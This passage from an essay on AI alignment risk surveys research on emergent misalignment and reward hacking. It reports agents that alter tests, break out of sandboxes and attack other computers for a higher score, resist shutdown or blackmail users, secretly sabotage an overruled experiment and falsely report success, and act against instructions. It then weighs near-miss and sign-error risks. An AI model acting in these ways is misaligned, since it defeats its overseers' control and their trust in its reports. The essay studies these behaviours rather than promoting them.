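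The word "character" may still suggest too much unity. Most of the ten components that Wang and colleagues studied involve sarcasm or fiction, so some of the malice might be closer to parody. It can't all be parody, because the graders excluded absurd answers, and the copies trained on subtle errors gave fewer absurd answers but slightly more malicious ones. The kind of bad behaviour also depended on the training set. The copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while the others more often gave harmful advice.

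The bad character was also easy to remove. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent. This is reassuring about this particular failure, but the fix works only if someone notices the problem and can retrain the model.

### Learning to cheat

A model can also get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may change the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model in its experiments exploited flaws in how tasks were set up, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made this substantially more frequent.

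AI systems now often cheat in some settings. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites two examples. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set, an AI reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Both percentages depend heavily on the tasks, and the second also depends on the reviewer.

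We would expect a system whose goal gives no weight to people to cheat. But if emergent misalignment works as Wang and colleagues think, learning to cheat might also turn a model into a bad character, and an Anthropic study in November 2025 found signs of this. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic told models about possible cheats, either in their instructions or through invented articles and blog posts in their training text. The models then practised on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training and learned to cheat. Afterwards they also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people.

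One remedy that worked was "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. This fits the explanation based on characters. If cheating is allowed, a helpful assistant might cheat about as readily as a villain, so cheating is no longer evidence of villainy. In the malicious adviser example, the factor of 90 falls to about 1, so the odds barely change.

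Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with four open models and three known cheats. As a control, they trained models the same way with the cheats disabled. Most of their models learned to cheat, but they misbehaved inconsistently in other ways. Among the models that learned of the cheats only from invented articles, the most misaligned one misbehaved an average of 12.8 percent of the time across six tests. Almost all of this came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. In two of the four models, the invented articles increased misbehaviour before the models had practised any cheating, which Anthropic had not found. When the team combined the articles with hints in the instructions, the largest model became less misaligned.

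In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the articles and hints and let two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, discover cheats for themselves. The models found many, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more than before on unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no other misbehaviour and scored around zero on nearly all of the tests from the Anthropic study. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning on bad examples produced it.

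Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a bad character. They suggest that the invented articles in the earlier studies may have taught models to associate cheating with malice. During training, they told GPT-OSS-120b that cheating would be terrible and evil, then rewarded it for cheating anyway. If models infer their character from the behaviour they are rewarded for, this should have made cheating stronger evidence of a bad one, but it had almost no effect on the tests for wider misbehaviour. Nearly all their training tasks involved software, though, and they admit that they may not have trained the models long enough.

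### A score as the goal

A further experiment by Anthropic researchers produced much more harmful behaviour, though still not like a villain's. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks, all known to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organizations' computers to get the answers to a test, even after describing the targets as real. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorized attacks, which supports the idea that learning to cheat was responsible.

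The same model seemed well behaved when there was no grader to satisfy. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. That reasoning may not reveal the real cause of its behaviour, but its good behaviour when no score was at stake also suggests that it was pursuing the score. A model with broader malicious aims would presumably have used some of the other opportunities to misbehave.

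In July 2026, agents running at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer in their test worked. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) describes the agents' long effort to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. A six-day investigation can't establish what motivated the agents, but an interest in the scorer is closer to the behaviour of Qi and Wright's model than to hatred of people or a general desire for power.

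*Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (Redwood Research, 2026) likewise reports that released models appear to cheat because it raises their score. This is the failure so far that most resembles a paperclip maximizer, with the score in place of paperclips and the computers' owners as obstacles.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a system that seeks reward for its current actions doesn't generally share a goal with other copies of itself, and that many such systems would be satisfied with modest resources. A schemer whose goals require control of the world's resources would not be, just as a system built to make as many paperclips as possible is harder to satisfy than one built to deliver milk within ten minutes. Redwood Research still thinks that far more capable reward-seeking systems would pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

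It may also be hard to tell which kind of system one has. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model thinks its grader will reward. This covers both a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification and gain influence later. The second kind could behave exactly like the first during training and then continue after the task was over.

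### Shutdown and resources

A system that breaks into a computer to raise a score is already seeking access as a means to an end. Instrumental convergence is the broader prediction that systems with many different goals would protect themselves and collect resources.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted being shut down, misrepresented what they were doing or, in some cases, tried to copy themselves onto other machines. Chin attributes this to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation, not to a survival instinct. In some of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

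These were adversarial scenarios, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. The behaviour alone also doesn't show that a model inferred that it needed to survive. Human writing contains many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model might simply imitate those machines.

In principle an experiment could separate these explanations. Let p be the chance that a task succeeds if the model keeps running, and q the chance if someone shuts it down. If the model's only goal is to complete the task, avoiding shutdown raises the chance of success by p − q. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, that gives it a strong reason to resist. But if a second system can finish the job equally well, q rises to 0.9 and the reason disappears. A model imitating a rebellious machine might still resist just as much.

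Yudelson and Ivanov's study includes a more direct test of whether a model would take extra resources. They gave their cheating models a calculation that they could speed up by obtaining more processors than they were allowed. Training on other tasks made a model steadily more inclined to cheat on this one. But its main unexpected trick was to do long calculations before the timed part and reuse the results, which takes no extra processors. More computing power was useful for the goal, as the theory predicts, but doing the work in advance was easier. This is only one test in a restricted setting, so it is weak evidence about a system that could build its own data centres.

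*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a different motive. In a fictional scenario, an AI agent at a research laboratory has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent, and the experiment is about to start. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would appear to work while doing nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked very specific questions.

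Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Nine of the other models blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team.

In another scenario, a man who is closing down his company tries to keep his investors from finding out about a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes helped him. But in one run it found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop taking actions.

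A paperclip maximizer would not care about consent or defrauded investors. Models that override people for moral reasons are more like the near misses imagined in the earlier debate, and their reasons could sometimes be good. The first scenario is harder to interpret, because an AI that defends a model's ability to withhold consent might be acting out of concern for others or to protect something like its own interests.

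The rates don't show how common such behaviour is outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, partly by working with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly at similar rates whether or not it wrote this, but 20 runs are too few to rule out an effect. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the older blackmail tests, so developers can at least reduce a failure once they know about it.

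### Neither superintelligent nor random

None of these systems was a superintelligence. They couldn't have taken the Earth's resources even if their goals had called for it, so the fact that they didn't try is weak evidence about a system that could. People could also limit the failures that did occur. OpenAI could discard the model with the reversed sign, and Wang and colleagues could repair theirs with a little more training. A slightly wrong goal that leads to copied summaries at GPT-2's level of ability might lead to something much worse in a system that searches far harder for high scores.

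None of these systems had a randomly drawn goal. They all started from models trained on human text, and people then chose the examples or rewards for the rest of their training. Even the experiments that rewarded cheating used tasks that people had written and tests that people cared about. Goals picked at random according to the length of the programs that specify them might produce systems that are nothing like a villain or a reward-seeker.

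The record contains several kinds of botched system but no random AGI to compare them with. Ordinary training can produce both indifference and malice, sometimes from similar mistakes. How often either would survive in an AGI that people had tried hard to make safe depends on how developers handle such mistakes before the system is too powerful to correct.

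## Whether attempting a careful design raises or lowers the danger

Nobody can simply choose to have a Friendly AI. A project can only choose whether to attempt one, and the attempt might end in success, in extinction or in something worse. To compare trying with not trying, count extinction as 0, success as 1 and a worse-than-extinction outcome as −H. If an attempt succeeds with probability s and ends worse than extinction with probability h, its expected value is

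s × 1 + h × (−H) = s − hH

Suppose that an AGI built without attempting a careful design always causes extinction, and that extinction is worth 0 and success is worth 1. Attempting a careful design is then better only if s, the chance of success, is greater than hH, where h is the chance of an outcome worse than extinction and H is how far below 0 that outcome falls. If s is 20 percent and H is 100, h has to be below 0.2 percent. If H is 10,000, h has to be below 0.002 percent. If H is 1, the attempt is better whenever success is more likely than an outcome worse than extinction.

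A person whose H is 100 would prefer certain extinction to a gamble between a wonderful future and a horrible one, unless the wonderful future were more than a hundred times as likely. People who think that no amount of happiness makes up for torture have no finite H, and by this test they would reject an attempt at careful design if it carried any chance of torture.

The worst outcomes may also be very unlikely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) judges the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. The comparison still depends on h multiplied by H, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

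### If an unaimed AGI doesn't always kill everyone

An AGI built without the attempt might leave people alive. Let a be the probability that it does, and g the value of the future they would have. It might also create suffering workers or simulations, so let h₀ be its own probability of an outcome worse than extinction. The attempt is now better if

s − ag > (h − h₀)H

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the unaimed AGI spares people, and that their future is half as good as success. This is worth 0.05. With H still at 100, the attempt can then add at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of something worse than extinction. If the chance of sparing people is 50 percent, not trying is worth 0.25, and an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success loses even if it adds no such risk at all. (A failed attempt might spare people too, and that would raise s.)

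The right-hand side includes only the risk that a serious attempt adds. If an indifferent AGI has a 1 percent chance of filling its computers with suffering minds, and a serious attempt lowers that chance to 0.9 percent, the attempt is better on that count as well.

All of this assumes that somebody will build an AGI whatever the careful project does. If nobody else would build one, not making the attempt is worth far more than 0, and an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success looks reckless.

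### Karnofsky's objection

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an AGI set to maximize a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. A LessWrong thread from that year, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, reproduces his argument. He imagined that the Singularity Institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky thought that if the institute then switched the AGI on, there was a more than 90 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AGI would bring about.

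Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that a proof of safety might contain an error or use the wrong definition of "safe", as often happens with security proofs in cryptography even after decades of research. Karnofsky thought this understated the risk. The programmers might implement their values correctly and find that the values are catastrophic. Or the utility function might be fine, but the AGI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that didn't show until the AGI had made large changes. He based these concerns on his belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

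A reader immediately replied that not trying is even worse, because it almost certainly produces an unfriendly AGI. The first formula supports this. When H is 100, even a 10 percent chance of success is better than none, as long as h stays below 0.1 percent. Karnofsky's figure therefore doesn't count against trying unless there is a better alternative. He thought there was one, which was to build tools instead of agents that act on their own goals. He accused the institute of encouraging people to build agents, which he considered more dangerous.

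Other readers questioned whether everything would depend on a single untested design. One asked who had ever proposed not testing. Another expected the first self-improving AGI to come after several generations of AIs that don't improve themselves but are much better than people at finding proofs. That reader thought this would reduce, but not eliminate, the chance of an AGI with a slightly wrong goal. Developers now test and retrain their models constantly, so they have the feedback Karnofsky wanted, but only for failures that show up before a system is too powerful to correct.

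### Does trying make the worst outcomes more likely?

Karnofsky defined an "unfavorable outcome" as one equivalent to what an unfriendly AGI would cause, so his 90 percent didn't include anything worse. A participant in the thread separately argued that work on Friendly AI lowers the chance of extinction but raises the chance of a "semi-FAI" whose world is worse than a universe without minds, which the participant counted as zero. Someone else replied that only a fairly specific kind of semi-FAI would be that bad, suggested calling it "evil AI", and asked whether it was more likely when the builders aim for Friendliness or when they don't.

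The participant tentatively thought it was more likely when they aim for it. When asked for reasons, people mostly linked to other discussions, including *The AI design space near the FAI*. One commenter reluctantly agreed that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a Friendly one and make a sign error. Another was unsure which kind of project was riskier, but speculated that an AGI from a failed Friendliness project would have a more stable goal system, so if its goals were bad, the outside pressures and bargains that might soften a messier AGI would have no effect on it.

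One author suggested that an AGI might see a bungled attempt at Friendliness as a continuing threat, but thought this unlikely, mainly because the people who built the first AIs probably wouldn't be trying to guarantee Friendliness. The author worried more that a Friendly AI team might rush to finish before a rival.

SignFlip makes it plausible that trying raises the chance of an evil AI, but this isn't enough to show that people shouldn't try. If an attempt raises h from one in a million to one in 100,000, the extra risk lowers the expected value by less than 0.001 when H is 100, while a 20 percent chance of success adds 0.2. The participant who started the exchange partly recognized this, noting that any way of preventing human extinction also leaves more people alive to suffer in a terrible future, and was willing to withdraw the argument if it amounted to caring only about suffering.

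The extra risk depends on how many of the goals near a Friendly AI's are terrible. Muehlhauser called this an open strategic question in a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, and gave it as a reason for moving from strategy to technical research that year. Yudkowsky's remarks in the same conversation suggest that a competent team would seldom face odds like 20 percent. He was very sceptical that anyone could be justifiably 90 percent confident that a superintelligence would work, yet unable to raise that to 99.99999 percent with a bit more effort. He also doubted that statistical testing alone could get a team to 90 percent, because a superintelligence would act in circumstances that no test had covered.

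If he is right, a team that estimates its chance of success at 20 percent doesn't yet know how to build a Friendly AI. It should keep working if it can wait, though a team racing a careless rival may not be able to.

### Tomasik's curve

Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering compares alignment research with taxation. A tax rate of zero raises no revenue, and a rate of 100 percent might raise none either, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income. Revenue peaks somewhere in between, a pattern known as the Laffer curve. Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss similarly rises and then falls as alignment research improves. With no research, the AGI pursues something like paperclips, which is too far from human values to be a near miss, and with perfect research it gets those values right.

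In a toy model of the choice whether to attempt a careful design, x measures the quality of alignment research from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the AGI's goal concerns people with probability x, and that a goal that concerns people is correct with probability x. It also assumes that the average near miss, a goal that concerns people but is incorrect, is as bad as success is good.

| Quality of research, x | Indifferent AGI | Near miss | Success | Expected value |
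|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 19% | 6% | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19% | 56% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The risk of a near miss rises until x reaches 0.5, but the expected value starts to rise at 0.25, because from then on the growing chance of success outweighs the added risk of a near miss. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a little more research raises the expected value, but not to what it would have been with no research. So someone could think both that the field should never have started and that it should now continue. If near misses are usually milder than assumed here, research becomes worthwhile at a lower x.

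An AGI indifferent to people, at the left end of the curve, may no longer be a possible outcome. Developers train models on human text and human judgements for commercial reasons, so even a company with no interest in safety could end up with an AGI whose goals concern people. If so, more alignment research would mainly turn near misses into successes. But the models that broke into computers for a higher score suggest that careless training can still produce something close to indifference.

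Tomasik notes that his curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and that success would bring large benefits according to many value systems. He thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

For someone who cares only about suffering, Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation makes H about a million. If an attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, its chance of a sign error would then have to be below one in five million. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such problems, but he is less sure that anyone should write it into an AGI.

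### The climber and the chalk

Safety work could also be harmful without producing a near miss. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

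1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose AI doubles in power every year and the damage from a failure doubles with it. If safety measures delay the first failure from year three to year six, the damage is eight times as great.

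Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. "Optimists" expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. "Mitigators" accept that a failure will come but want to limit the damage. "Holists" object to focusing on the size of the first failure, since people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it.

They argue against optimism and mitigation that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system, however, can do damage without being aimed. They also argue that if AI makes safety and danger grow together, danger will sometimes outpace safety, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

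The holists have the best reply, and Cappelen and colleagues give an example of it themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI disasters aren't so certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is fair, but the argument then depends on whether a moderate AI disaster would make people stop or take more care.

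It also depends on early failures being survivable. If AI becomes far more capable than people in one jump, there may be no stage when it is weak enough for people to survive its failure. Once a failure would kill everyone, more power can make it worse only if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues think some are, since an AI could also enslave and torture people.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. In the first formula, that premise sets s to zero, and if s is zero, no attempt with any chance of an outcome worse than extinction can pass the test. In *Defending Alignment*, a response to a related paper by Cappelen and others, Svarc (2025) objects that they haven't shown that extremely powerful AIs will come into destructive conflict with humanity.

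Commenting on a LessWrong post about the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader said it overlooked the main safety measure people were arguing for, which is to stop developing more capable AI. Another thought the paper's argument was excellent and worried that it applied to their own alignment proposals, but added that people were rushing ahead without any promising methods. If developers would move just as fast without such methods, withholding them would not reduce the danger.

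The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities, however good the researchers' intentions. For example, an airline won't pay for an assistant that insults its passengers, so research that makes the assistant polite also helps fund a more powerful one. This objection applies to research that makes AIs more useful, and much less to research whose only purpose is to make a failure less terrible.

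### Keeping away from the worst goals

Yudkowsky advises keeping well away from outcomes worse than death. This rules out giving an AGI an exact description of human values, since a single sign error would make the AGI work against those values. Even without an error, an extortionist could learn from the description which threats would be most effective.

He considers adding a decoy. The makers could give the AGI a utility function that ranks one event as worse than any torture: a particular meaningless code being written on a piece of paper. If the function's sign flipped, the AGI would cover the universe with such papers, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But an unflipped AGI would notice that this event is a danger only because its own utility function singles it out. It would therefore leave the decoy out when it designed its successor, and the successor would be unprotected.

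His deeper solution is never to give an early AGI a full description of human values. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all effects its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people would give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse. If the sign of its goal were flipped, the AGI would seek outcomes labelled "bad" but have no reason to prefer torturing people to killing them.

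A drawback of the single label is that even an AGI with the correct sign wouldn't distinguish between death and torture, so if it couldn't avoid both, it might choose either. The proposal also fits badly with current methods, since a model trained on human text learns about the horrors people have imagined. Knowing about torture isn't the same as having a goal that refers to it, but language models have taken on villainous characters after training on bad advice, which suggests that a small amount of training can turn such knowledge into behaviour.

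Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep an AI's design similarly far from one that would cause ordinary extinction, because any design powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it.

### Making failure mild

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, assumes that control may fail and asks how to make the result less terrible. He suggests a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. For projects that take few precautions, he suggests "dummy goals" for testing. These would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress with, and they would lead to a decent outcome if the AGI unexpectedly became superintelligent. Persuading a careless project to use one would be difficult.

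A backup check helps less if one mistake can defeat both it and the main goal. Suppose the main goal is wrong 10 percent of the time and the check misses a wrong goal 10 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, a wrong goal gets through 1 percent of the time. If the same misunderstanding of human values causes both, it could be as much as 10 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that safety measures in general protect against failure only to the extent that they don't fail together.

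Choosing a mild goal is also harder than it looks. An AGI that wants only to protect a single paperclip seems safer than one that wants as many as possible. But Gloor points out that a "paperclip protector", unlike a maximizer, has nothing better to do with its resources. It could spend whole galaxies simulating possible threats, and some of the simulated creatures might suffer. A modest goal might therefore lower the chance that an AGI seizes everything, and yet lead to more suffering if it does. (Gloor adds that protectors may be easier to bargain with.)

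Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, whatever else they want. The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A promise of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would bring it the universe. Spread over time, this comes to about ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

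Paying an AI to cooperate doesn't require a description of human values, so it doesn't bring the AGI any closer to the opposite of those values. But like the bounded goals discussed earlier, it stops working once the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, and Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident. The hope is that weaker AIs would accept payment to reveal that their goals are wrong and to help make their successors safe.

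### When the attempt succeeds

So far success has counted as 1, which assumes that an AGI with the intended goal would be good for everyone. But its makers might want something terrible, such as punishing sinners, or they might care only about humans. Gloor calls an AGI that carries out such goals "controlled AI gone bad". Even a generous plan could go wrong. If the AGI gave each person alive a galaxy to rule as they liked, and one person in 10,000 enjoyed cruelty, about 800,000 galaxies would have cruel rulers.

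An AGI that serves a few people is the most worrying case. Those who would use one to take over the world are unlikely to be typical people, and some may want revenge, a motive that a paperclip maximizer lacks. But most people value friendship, play and happiness, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Many such rulers would probably leave a far better world than an indifferent AGI would, but a few might leave a much worse one.

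These few can matter a great deal. Suppose again that an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and that a quarter of the successes produce an AGI that serves a small group. If one such group in fifty uses it to build something worse than extinction, the probability of that outcome is 0.1 percent. With H at 100, this lowers the expected value of the attempt by 0.1, half of what the 20 percent chance of success added.

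Better engineering doesn't reduce the risk that an AGI's makers will use it to harm people, because the AGI would be working as they intended. A backup goal wouldn't take over, since the main goal would pass every check the makers had set. Yudkowsky's limited AGI, which avoids any effect its operators haven't approved, would protect people from its own errors but not from harm that its operators approved.
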